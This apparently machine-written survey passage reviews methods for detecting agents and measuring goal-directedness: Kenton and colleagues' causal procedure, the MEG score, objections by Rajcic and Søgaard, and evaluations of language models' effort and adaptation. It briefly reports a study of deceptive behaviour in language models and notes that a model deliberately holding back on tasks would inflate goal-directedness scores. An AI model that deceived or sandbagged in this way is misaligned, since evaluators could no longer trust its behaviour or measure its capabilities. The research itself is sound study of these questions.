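If a system satisfies all five, the procedure correctly identifies its causal arrows, its decisions and utilities, and which of those decisions and utilities belong to the same agent.

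The proof starts with a decision and a utility of the same agent further down the graph. By the fifth assumption, the experimenter can make each variable on the path between them copy the one before, so that the utility is 1 if the agent picks one option and 0 if it picks the other. By the second assumption, the agent picks the option that gives 1. If the experimenter then reverses the last link, the agent has to switch, so there is an arrow from the utility's mechanism to the agent's rule. If the experimenter cuts the decision off from its effects, all rules are equally good, and by the third assumption the agent stops responding to such changes, which makes the arrow terminal.

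The guarantee against false positives is much less impressive. The proof that the procedure never labels an ordinary variable as a decision relies on the fourth assumption, which rules out ordinary variables with the feature the procedure looks for. So the theorem shows that the procedure will find agents of the kind game theory describes, but it gives no independent reason to think that everything with an incoming terminal edge is an agent. The second assumption also excludes real mice and people, who don't always choose the best option.

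Kenton and colleagues state weaker conditions under which the procedure will find a decision, though it may also label other variables as decisions. The set of variables must include a utility, or an intermediate variable leading to one, that matters enough to the agent to shape its behaviour. Some intervention must also change which policy is best, and the agent must be able to respond to that intervention.

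A ball in a bowl is a possible false positive, though Kenton and colleagues don't use this example. One variable is where the ball comes to rest, and another is its height there. If someone reshapes the bowl so that its lowest point is further left, the ball comes to rest further left. If someone replaces the bowl with a flat floor, the ball's position no longer affects its height, and raising the floor doesn't make the ball roll. Both conditions hold, so the procedure labels the resting place a decision and the height a utility. An experimenter could avoid this by including the slope as an object-level variable, because the law by which the ball responds to slopes never changes, but the procedure doesn't require this.

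The procedure can also miss agents when its assumptions fail. In one of Kenton and colleagues' examples, an agent's choice affects another agent's utility but not its own, and the procedure labels that choice a chance variable. Someone who makes a standing threat may be in this position, because carrying out the threat gains them nothing, although being known to carry out such threats changes what others do. When two agents share a utility, the procedure merges them into one.

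### Frozen policies and borrowed goals

In reinforcement learning, developers usually train a policy and then freeze it. If someone later changes what its actions do, the frozen policy keeps acting as it did before. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a learned policy is in general not an agent, but that the training process that produced it is, because training in the changed world would have led to a different policy. They reason the same way about a thermostat and its designers.

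This conflicts with Orseau and colleagues, who treat AlphaGo's policy network as an agent. If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would still play for more territory and lose. By Kenton and colleagues' reasoning, it is therefore not an agent on its own.

Kenton and colleagues accept that having to include the creation process may seem inconvenient, but defend the requirement by arguing that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. In the discussion below the paper's online announcement, co-author Tom Everitt extends this to biology. He treats a spinal reflex as the result of a decision by evolution, since humans who had evolved under other conditions would have had different reflexes.

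The defence does explain how a frozen policy differs from the rock in the pipe. Neither would respond if the world changed now, but the policy is the way it is because of its effects, while the rock's size is an accident. Varying the training environment to see how the resulting policy changes would therefore be a useful experiment.

However, almost any artefact passes the test if its creation process counts. A doorstop, for example, would have had a different shape if doors were different. The test can then show that something selected the doorstop for its effects, but it no longer distinguishes agents from tools. Everitt suggests a narrower class of "proper agents", which are agents in themselves and don't merely inherit agency from evolution, design or training. He thinks an ant would probably not belong to this class but a human would, because people can adapt to a new environment without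 evolving again. He describes his thoughts on this as half-developed.

Another problem is that the creation process and its product can have different goals. Suppose a training program always puts the cheese on the right, and the mouse's frozen policy is to go right. If the program had put the cheese on the left, the policy would have been to go left, so the training process counts as an agent whose goal is cheese. But the frozen policy goes right whether or not there is cheese there. Testing the training process may therefore give the wrong answer about what a deployed AI will do, because that depends on the policy.

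*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which behaviour shows agency only if the objective driving it belongs to the system. The paper finds that none of its experiments on deception in language models can establish this, because a model's training and prompt are enough to explain the deceptive behaviour, so the objective could have come entirely from outside. This standard does not count doorstops as agents, but it is also hard to apply to people, since their objectives were shaped by evolution and upbringing.

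### Learning within one conversation

A language model's output depends on everything earlier in the conversation, including the results of its own actions, so it isn't simply a frozen policy, even though its weights normally stay fixed while people use it. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had language models attempt the same task many times. Each new prompt contained the earlier attempts and their numerical rewards. The answers improved as this record grew, for instance on puzzles that require making 24 from four numbers. Performance dropped when the researchers left out the rewards.

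This counts as a change of policy if we define the policy as the way the model handles the task at a given point, with the earlier attempts as its experience. It doesn't count if we define the policy as the fixed function from the whole conversation to the next output, because that function never changes. Kenton and colleagues' treatment of repeated trials supports the first definition. One of their examples is a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. They count its choice as a decision because its rule in the second round depends on what happened in the first, even though the program's code stays the same. A language model with fixed weights can qualify in the same way. The second definition would also disqualify the mouse, because we could treat its memory of earlier trials as one more input to a brain that works by fixed laws.

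It is not yet clear whether language models adapt when the consequences of their actions change. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with people on several psychological tasks. In one, players sort cards by an unstated rule that changes over time, and most of the models did better than the 120 people who took it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports a weaker result for Centaur, a language model trained to imitate people in psychology experiments. The task closely resembles the reversal of the cheese. One option gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials these probabilities switched. Centaur moved away from the first option only weakly on average, and in some runs not at all.

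*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) comes closest to intervening on a mechanism. Ye gave AI agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, and only one group was reliable at a time. After turn 40, Ye split each run into branches. In one branch the same group stayed reliable, and in another a group that had never been reliable took over. The tools' names and descriptions stayed the same, so the agents could learn of the change only from successes and failures. The table gives the share of turns on which each model called all three groups in these two branches, and the share on which it failed to call the reliable group after the change.

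| Model | All three groups, no change | All three groups, after the change | Reliable group missed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 51% | 13% |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 20% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 15% | 57% |

All four models behaved differently when the reliable group changed, which is the kind of response that gives an arrow between mechanisms, but they didn't all adapt well. GPT-5.5 mostly kept the reliable group in use by trying everything, while Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite missed it more often than not. Instructions made a large difference to some of the models. When Ye told them to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, but MiMo-v2.5's rose only from 0.13 to 0.15. The score is the probability that calls picked at random, one from each period after a change,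 all went to the reliable group. Ye didn't test the second condition for a terminal edge, which is that the models stop adapting once their calls make no difference to anything.

A yes-or-no test puts these four models in the same class, but several researchers have proposed degrees of adaptation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, in *Agency from a causal perspective*, suggest measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts, and to which changes. They borrow Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning, or by learning from others. They put language models at the highest level, learning from others, because people can teach them in the prompt. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the definition from *Discovering Agents* but rank language models lower, because their scale is based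 on what changes inside a system rather than where its lessons come from. On this scale, language models are lowest because they adapt only to context, robotic grippers that update their own parameters come next, and humans are at the top because they can revise the way they learn.

### What the experimenter must be able to change

To apply the full procedure, the experimenter must be able to measure and set every mechanism separately, including decision rules. With several agents, this means imposing a rule on all of them except the one under test, which is feasible in a software simulation but not with a group of people. Kenton and colleagues also allow thought experiments, but their results depend on what the modeller already believes about how the system would respond.

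The number of experiments grows quickly with the number of variables. With ten object-level variables and their ten mechanisms, there are 380 ordered pairs to check. Even if each variable had only two settings, ruling out a single arrow could require trying more than 260,000 combinations of the other 18. In the discussion of the announcement, Zachary Kenton roughly estimates that the running time grows with the square of the number of variables, but this counts only the pairs, not the combinations tested for each pair. He suggests merging variables when the search takes too long. Kenton and colleagues add that other discovery algorithms may be faster if the experimenter can assume more about the system.

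The system must also be able to learn of the change. Humans can simply be told, while an animal may need many trials. If the system doesn't respond, it may not be an agent, but it may also have failed to notice the change, or the change may have been too small. For instance, even a perfectly rational mouse has no reason to change its rule if the chance of cheese on the right drops from 0.9 to 0.6. A response is therefore much more informative than the lack of one. When there are several agents, some may know about a change while others don't. Earlier work assumed that either all the agents could see an intervention before choosing their policies or none could. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to cases where only some can.

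Ryan Carey, commenting on the same announcement, doubts that this is a full procedure for identifying agents. Someone first has to divide the variables of a physical system into object-level variables and mechanisms, and he thinks there is no objectively right answer to whether, say, a spinal reflex counts as a policy. Everitt replies that repeated trials supply a natural division, since whatever stays fixed within a trial and changes between trials is a mechanism. This works for the mouse, but it is less clear that it works for people, who can revise their rule in the middle of a trial after a single surprise. Everitt also says that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that it hardly matters for this purpose whether practical algorithms exist. *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) repeats the abstract of the 2023 journal version,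 which is more cautious than the original. The claim there is to discover "the presence of agents", given a set of variables and under certain assumptions.

Later work has used parts of the framework for other purposes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses the same kind of graph to compare theories of rational choice. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) also relies on interventions, but the observer first chooses the boundary between system and environment, and the method then measures how disturbances on each side affect the other.

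In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) infer what an agent knows from its responses to interventions. Their algorithm starts with a known agent and varies the mix of two environments to find the point at which the agent's best decision changes. For the mouse, that point is where the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. These switching points carry information about the probabilities behind the agent's choices, and with enough of them the algorithm can reconstruct a causal model of the environment. The Causal Incentives Working Group, which includes both Richens and Everitt, summarises the result as showing that a system needs a causal model to generalise robustly when conditions change.

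## Measuring how far behaviour is directed at a goal

The causal procedure gives only a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of degree, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better a goal predicts a system's behaviour than a uniform guess does.

A goal doesn't predict behaviour on its own, because a system may pursue it well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that some policy could reach. For each level, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. From this family of policies they pick the one that best predicts what the system does, and subtract the score of a uniform guess:

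$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \text{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|D|}\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy and $\Pi_U$ is the family of maximally random policies for the utility function $U$. The sum is over the system's decisions $D$. For each decision, $\text{Pa}_D$ is what the system observes beforehand and $|D|$ is the number of options.

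For the mouse that sees the cheese on its left or right, the family contains every policy that goes to the cheese with a fixed probability, the same on both sides. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the policy with probability 0.8 predicts it best. The average log-probability of this prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. For a uniform guess it is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats. A mouse that never misses scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats. In this symmetrical example, each score equals the mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move, measured in nats.

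With several decisions in a row, the calculation is still manageable if the system can see the full state of its environment at each step. A single parameter $\beta$ then determines how strongly each policy in the family favours better actions. At $\beta=0$ the policy chooses uniformly at random, and when $\beta$ is large it almost always takes the best action. The best-fitting $\beta$ is the one at which the model policy achieves the same expected utility as the system's actual policy. For a known goal in a given environment of this kind, the score therefore depends only on expected utility, so two policies that achieve the same amount get the same score even if they act quite differently.

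### Properties of the score

Doubling a utility function or adding a constant to it doesn't change the goal it represents. It doesn't change the MEG either, because the best-fitting $\beta$ adjusts. If $\beta$ were fixed at 1, doubling the cheese's utility from ±1 to ±2 would change the perfect mouse's average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018.

The score is zero for a system that acts uniformly at random. It is also zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect, because all policies then do equally well and the most random of them is the uniform one. The maximum score is the sum, over all the system's decisions, of the logarithm of the number of options at each decision. A system reaches this maximum if it follows the only optimal policy.

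A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always goes to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that the score measures how unlikely the system's performance is to be accidental, and always avoiding the cheese is no more likely to be an accident than always reaching it. Anyone who disagrees can make the score negative when a policy does worse than chance.

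If the observer doesn't know the goal, the score is the highest MEG over a class of candidate utility functions, such as all those that depend on certain target variables. The choice of these variables can change the result completely.

### Scores in CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top row. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. Wind pushes it one square further up than intended with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

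In one experiment, researchers enlarged the goal to cover up to four squares and computed an optimal policy for each version. They scored each policy against its true goal and against the best goal that a small neural network could find.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true goal | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

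MacDermott and colleagues report that the score for the true goal falls as the task gets easier, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of a goal. The score does fall across the first three rows, but it rises in the fourth. The score for the best goal found stays between about 32 and 35. The optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed at the narrower goal of reaching those squares. With a single goal square, the network found a goal that scored lower than the true one. The search can stop at a local optimum, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score any goal could get.

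In the other experiment, the policy took random actions with probability $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the score for the true goal was only 2.4, and by $\varepsilon=0.5$ it was 0.20. The score for the best goal found fell more slowly, from 26.1 to 2.9. A score of 2.4 is surprisingly low for a policy that still acts optimally about nine times in ten. The score depends only on the utility earned, and a few slips next to a cliff probably reduce that utility sharply.

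### Chance as the only rival

MEG tests whether a goal predicts a system's behaviour better than chance, whereas the test of Orseau and colleagues compares the goal's predictions with those of a mechanical rule. Simple, regular systems such as thermostats therefore count as goal-directed more easily under MEG. MEG also handles noise better, because a random walk scores near zero and doesn't have to be classified as either an agent or a device.

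MEG tends to overestimate goal-directedness when the record of behaviour is short. If the observer has a record instead of the policy itself, MacDermott and colleagues average over the record and call the result an unbiased estimate. But the observer chooses the best-fitting policy after seeing the record, which pushes the estimate up. After one trial, even a mouse that moves at random scores the full 0.69, because either "always goes to the cheese" or "always avoids the cheese" will fit that trial perfectly. The posterior of Orseau and colleagues would still be 0.5. MEG's error shrinks as the record gets longer.

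MEG has a practical advantage over the causal procedure of Kenton and colleagues because nobody has to label variables as mechanisms. In the mouse example, the causal procedure finds an agent only if someone has added these labels, whereas the MEG score is the same either way. However, the observer must be able to run other policies in the environment, and the score covers only the conditions in which the system actually operates. The rock that fits the pipe gets the maximum score of ln 100, or 4.6 nats, if the observer treats its size as a choice among 100. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that computing MEG under interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

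### Missing cheese and black holes

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Several of its objections are variations on the mouse example.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse lives in a world without cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so they conclude that wandering about is indistinguishable from looking for cheese, and that the definition makes any system goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. MacDermott and colleagues' result that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect already answers this objection. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score here, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but it matters little if the score measures evidence, because a mouse can't show that it wants cheese by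 getting it when there is none. The same result covers their example of a stone that craves cheese but can't move, as they largely concede.

In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the result still applies, since the mouse's choices lead to different states. As MacDermott and colleagues state it, the result requires a causal graph with no path from the decision to the goal, and a graph of this case might contain one. But their proof works whenever all policies have the same expected utility. The score is therefore zero here too if the utility depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the black hole.

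The objection about how finely to specify a goal is much harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and these goals often predict the same behaviour. When MacDermott and colleagues tested a policy in CliffWorld with four goal squares, a goal found by their network scored 35.4, while the goal they had optimised the policy for scored 18.9. They also prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through some intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. If a mouse can relieve its hunger only by getting cheese, it will score at least as high for getting cheese as for relieving hunger. This helps detect goals early, because a system with a goal for next week will also appear to have one for tomorrow, but it also means that a high score can't show whether a goal is a means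 or an end.

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation, two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the causal graph contains a loop, and that the game-theoretic methods for such cases become intractable as the number of possible decisions grows. None of MacDermott and colleagues' propositions cover this case. An observer could treat the second mouse as part of the first one's environment and score the first as before, but the score would hold only while the second mouse kept the same policy, which is a serious restriction for an AI that interacts with people.

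### Probing for goals inside a network

MacDermott and colleagues think looking inside a system could help with both the choice of variables and changes in conditions. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera try a version of this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They call a policy goal-directed if it is more likely to come from optimising a random reward function than from picking actions at random. A stricter definition compares sparse rewards, which attach to only a few states, with rewards that attach to every state. They train classifiers to tell which source a policy came from.

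In decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state, which optimised policies did less often. In a simulated taxi game, classifiers separated the training sets well, but their goal-directedness ratings hardly changed when Xu and Rivera broke working policies by altering 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

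To test language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-7B on a set of maths problems, calculating the training loss from either every token (the units of text the model processes) or only one or ten random tokens in each text. They trained a classifier on the models' internal activations and tried it on models fine-tuned on a different set of maths problems. It ranked the one-token, ten-token and all-token models in the right order, with an accuracy above 70% for those trained on all tokens. This shows that the training method leaves a trace in the activations, but not that the trace is a goal, because the labels recorded only each model's training method.

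Rajcic and Søgaard object that different systems can implement the same goal in different ways, and that a system need not fully represent its goal internally. For example, a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and probes that read the networks' raw weights identified the task no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probing in general, because probes usually read activations while the network is running. Rajcic and Søgaard also acknowledge that their choice of probe may explain the failure.

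### Ability and effort in language models

A low MEG may mean that a system doesn't pursue the goal, or that it does so incompetently. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want to separate these cases. They define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}}-R_{\text{random}}}$$

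$R_{\text{actual}}$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is the result of random actions, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is the best result that the model's abilities allow. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random towers average 15 cm, the model's abilities allow 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its score is then $(17 - 15)/(18 - 15) = 2/3$. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it achieves the best result those abilities allow.

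In one task, the model had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to stack two of them into the tallest tower it could. It could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.9 cm for one reading and about 0.3 cm for the average of ten. To find $R_{\text{able}}$, Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate the height of a block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, build the towers despite random disturbances, or do all of this together.

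Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, all of them now old. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model took fewer measurements per block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The ranking of the models was similar across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but they still fell short of what its abilities allowed. The length of the conversations didn't explain most of the shortfall, since Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time.

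The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it also holds back on the small task, $R_{\text{able}}$ is too low and the score too high. Everitt and colleagues also measure only pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a model that has learned to be brief may appear unmotivated when it is balancing two goals. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that allowing for ability could resolve the cases of the stone and the black hole, but the formula is undefined (0/0) there because all policies get the same result.

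A goal that predicts a model's choices in one setting may not affect its behaviour in another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utility functions to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries. These utilities predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations after reading that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. They preferred the work done after a direct appeal for effort 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to do better. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but anyone who measured goal-directedness only from the pairwise choices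 would have expected better work for the outcomes they ranked highly.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combine behavioural tests with probes. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model, find its way to a goal square in text grids. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in 7-by-7 grids and 79% in 15-by-15 grids. When they added a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. They suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

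They then trained a probe to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its activations. The maps were about 70 to 75% accurate and showed the model and the goal roughly in the right place. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal on the decoded map, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that many failures come from a poor picture of the grid, not a lack of goal-directedness. This figure probably overstates how many failures the map explains, because two of the four directions often lead towards the goal in an open grid, so some wrong moves will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activations, the model's moves changed only if they intervened in all layers at once, so they haven't yet shown that the model uses the map they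 decoded.

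## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

Both the causal procedure and MEG start from a list of variables that someone has chosen, and different lists can lead to different verdicts on the same physical system.

### A thermometer and its blueprint

In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, someone builds the thermometer, and its readings are either correct or not. The table shows the labels their procedure assigns when a modeller includes all three variables or leaves one out.

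| Variables in the graph | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

If the modeller omits a decision, the procedure labels that decision's children in the graph as decisions, and if a utility is omitted, it labels the utility's parents as utilities.

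These results are consistent because the thermometer's mechanism is different in each graph. In the full graph, the mechanism is how builders turn a blueprint into an instrument, which stays the same if people switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit. In the graph without the blueprint, it is the distribution of thermometers that get built. That distribution depends on the designer's work, so it changes with the scale.

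The labels still matter for prediction. Someone who relied on the third graph would conclude that the designer wants a particular kind of thermometer, and would be surprised when a new scale led to a new blueprint. If the modeller kept only the thermometer, it would have no second mechanism to respond to, and the procedure would find no agent.

### One learner or two agents

An actor-critic system is a reinforcement learner with two parts. The critic estimates the reward from each available action, and the actor uses these estimates to pick an action. The action affects the state of the world, which determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues take the actor's utility to be the critic's estimate for the action picked. They take the critic's utility to be $-(R-Y)^2$, where $R$ is the actual reward and $Y$ is that estimate.

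Suppose the critic rates left at 3 and right at 5. The actor goes right, and if the reward is 4, the critic's utility is −1. Now suppose the reward for going right drops to 1. If the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor keeps going right, because it only follows the ratings. If the critic can adapt, it lowers its rating for right and the actor switches to left. The critic therefore responds directly to changes in the world, while the actor responds only through the critic. They also have different utilities, so the procedure finds two agents.

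A coarser graph contains only the action, the state and the reward. This graph has one agent, which acts to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both graphs accurate.

Kenton and colleagues reject a third graph, which treats the critic as an agent but the actor as an ordinary chance variable. They credit the example to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who used it to question whether such diagrams reliably show a system's incentives. Under the usual single-agent analysis, this graph implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward, even though that is how it gets reward. The coarse graph is more useful here than the detailed two-agent graph because it shows this incentive directly. The single-agent analysis doesn't apply to the two-agent graph, and they leave a multi-agent version to future work.

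The third graph is also wrong, and an experiment could show it. The graph implies that the actor's rule is fixed, but if someone reversed the actor's utility, so that low ratings counted as good, the actor would learn to pick the action with the lowest rating.

### The mouse with and without mechanisms

MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal procedure finds an agent in the mouse example only if someone has labelled some variables as mechanisms. Without these labels, the procedure would return an error rather than find no agent, because its first step requires every variable to have a mechanism. The objection still holds, since the mouse is the same with or without the labels.

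Kenton and colleagues' analysis of a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks an option and receives a reward, shows how the labels arise. In a graph of two rounds, the payoff rates affect the first reward, which affects the rule that the algorithm uses in the second round. They then marginalise the first round by removing its choice and reward from the graph while keeping their effects. This leaves a direct arrow from the payoff rates to the rule. Finally, they merge the mechanisms of the two rounds. The arrow that identifies the algorithm as an agent thus summarises an ordinary chain of events. A modeller who drew every event separately, without labelling any mechanisms, would represent the same facts without identifying an agent.

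MEG needs no such labels. The observer adds the utility to the graph as a hypothesis instead of picking it from the variables already there, but still has to choose the decisions and the target variables.

### Trivial goals and finer variables

A mouse that always goes left, wherever the cheese is, gets the cheese half the time. Its MEG for getting cheese is zero, but its MEG for going left is 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions if the class of utility functions is rich enough.

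If a mouse always goes to the cheese, and the cheese is on the left half the time, no utility function over the mouse's moves alone scores above zero. The class of utility functions must therefore include ones that also depend on what the mouse observes, such as "left when the cheese is on the left, right when it is on the right". But any deterministic policy has a utility function of this kind that just restates the policy. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would tell us little.

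Two suggested fixes are to exclude the system's own actions from the targets or to penalise complicated utility functions. Excluding actions only helps if they are clearly distinct from their outcomes. The mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 for being on the left, which is an outcome, as well as for going left. A penalty would require someone to choose a language for describing goals, since the same goal can have a short description in one language and a long one in another.

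The score also depends on how finely the observer divides the options. Suppose a mouse stays where it is half the time and otherwise moves in a random direction. If the observer records only "stays" or "moves", the mouse looks random and its MEG for staying is zero. If the observer distinguishes 99 directions of movement, a uniform guess gives staying a probability of 0.01, and the same mouse scores 1.61 nats.

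Not every split has this effect. If the observer also records whether each move was fast or slow, a mouse that always reaches the cheese still scores 0.69 for getting it, because the goal's prediction and the uniform guess both lose ln 2. Dividing the target more finely can raise the score but never lower it, since any goal about the coarse target is also a goal about the fine one.

### Four arguments for frame-dependence

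Abel and colleagues argue that such choices affect every measurement of agency. They adopt a definition in which an agent is an individual, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. They argue that each of these properties depends on a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof to later work.

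Abel and colleagues illustrate individuality with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, Jiang (2019) points out in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that reinforcement learning engineers can treat the processing of raw observations as part of the agent or part of the environment. This choice changes the value functions, which give the reward that an agent can expect. But it doesn't necessarily change whether something counts as an agent, since the person may be an agent with or without the stick. Jiang also analyzes one common algorithm in a way that holds wherever the boundary is. The thermostat is a better example for Abel and colleagues, because Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only together with its designers.

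Abel and colleagues illustrate the second property by contrasting a bird that flaps its wings, which is the source of its movement, with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over, which isn't. They argue that whether a system is the source of its movement depends on the choice of causal variables, because the result of Kenton and colleagues' procedure does. The thermometer example doesn't quite support them, since there is an agent in all three graphs. The ball in the bowl does, because adding the slope to the graph makes the agent disappear. However, the choice between the ball's graphs with and without the slope is hardly arbitrary, since only the one with the slope includes the law that explains the ball's movement. The procedure also probably doesn't measure the source of an action at all, because it tests whether a system adapts, not where the energy for its movement comes from.

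Any behaviour fits some goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can have the goal of doing so, and a reward function that is zero everywhere is consistent with everything. Abel and colleagues rightly conclude that we need some further principle to identify meaningful goals, but it doesn't follow that the choice of principle is arbitrary, as they claim. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, yet some predict the next measurement much better than others. Similarly, the zero reward function fits every policy but predicts none, so its MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard make a stronger case by arguing that several interpretations of the same behaviour can each predict well in their own context, in which case predictive success would not single out one goal.

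For adaptivity, Abel and colleagues draw on the formal account of learning in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Barreto, Van Roy and colleagues, 2023). As *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains, the account starts from a set of basic behaviours, and an agent stops learning if it eventually settles on one for good. If the basic behaviours are "always go left" and "always go right", a mouse that follows the cheese keeps switching between them, so it never stops learning. If "go to the cheese" is itself a basic behaviour, the mouse has nothing left to learn. The argument that adaptivity depends on the choice of basic behaviours works, but researchers can limit the problem by stating which kind of adaptation they mean, as Kenton and colleagues do when they ask about changes in the effects of a system's actions.

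The argument is weaker where it moves from the four properties to agency itself. Abel and colleagues define agency as the combination of all four, so the verdict on agency can stay the same even when the verdict on one property changes. If a stone counts as adaptive in some frame but has no meaningful goal in any, it is never an agent. The argument therefore shows only that some verdicts change with the frame.

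### When a coarse model is faithful

One reply to Abel and colleagues is that some frames are better than others at predicting what a system will do and what would happen if someone intervened. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, ask when a coarse causal model, such as one of beliefs and desires, is faithful to a fine one, such as one of neurons. The basic requirement is

$$\tau\left(P_L^{\,i}\right)=P_H^{\,\omega(i)}$$

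Here $P_L^{\,i}$ is the distribution of outcomes in the fine model after intervention $i$, $\tau$ translates fine states into coarse ones, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding coarse intervention. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) explains that intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening.

In Beckers and Halpern's example, 99 voters belong to three groups of 33, and members of the same group respond alike to each of two advertisements. A coarse model with only the three group totals and the winner correctly gives the effect of running an advertisement, but it has no intervention that corresponds to changing one person's vote. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) describes such changes as partial interventions on a coarse variable.

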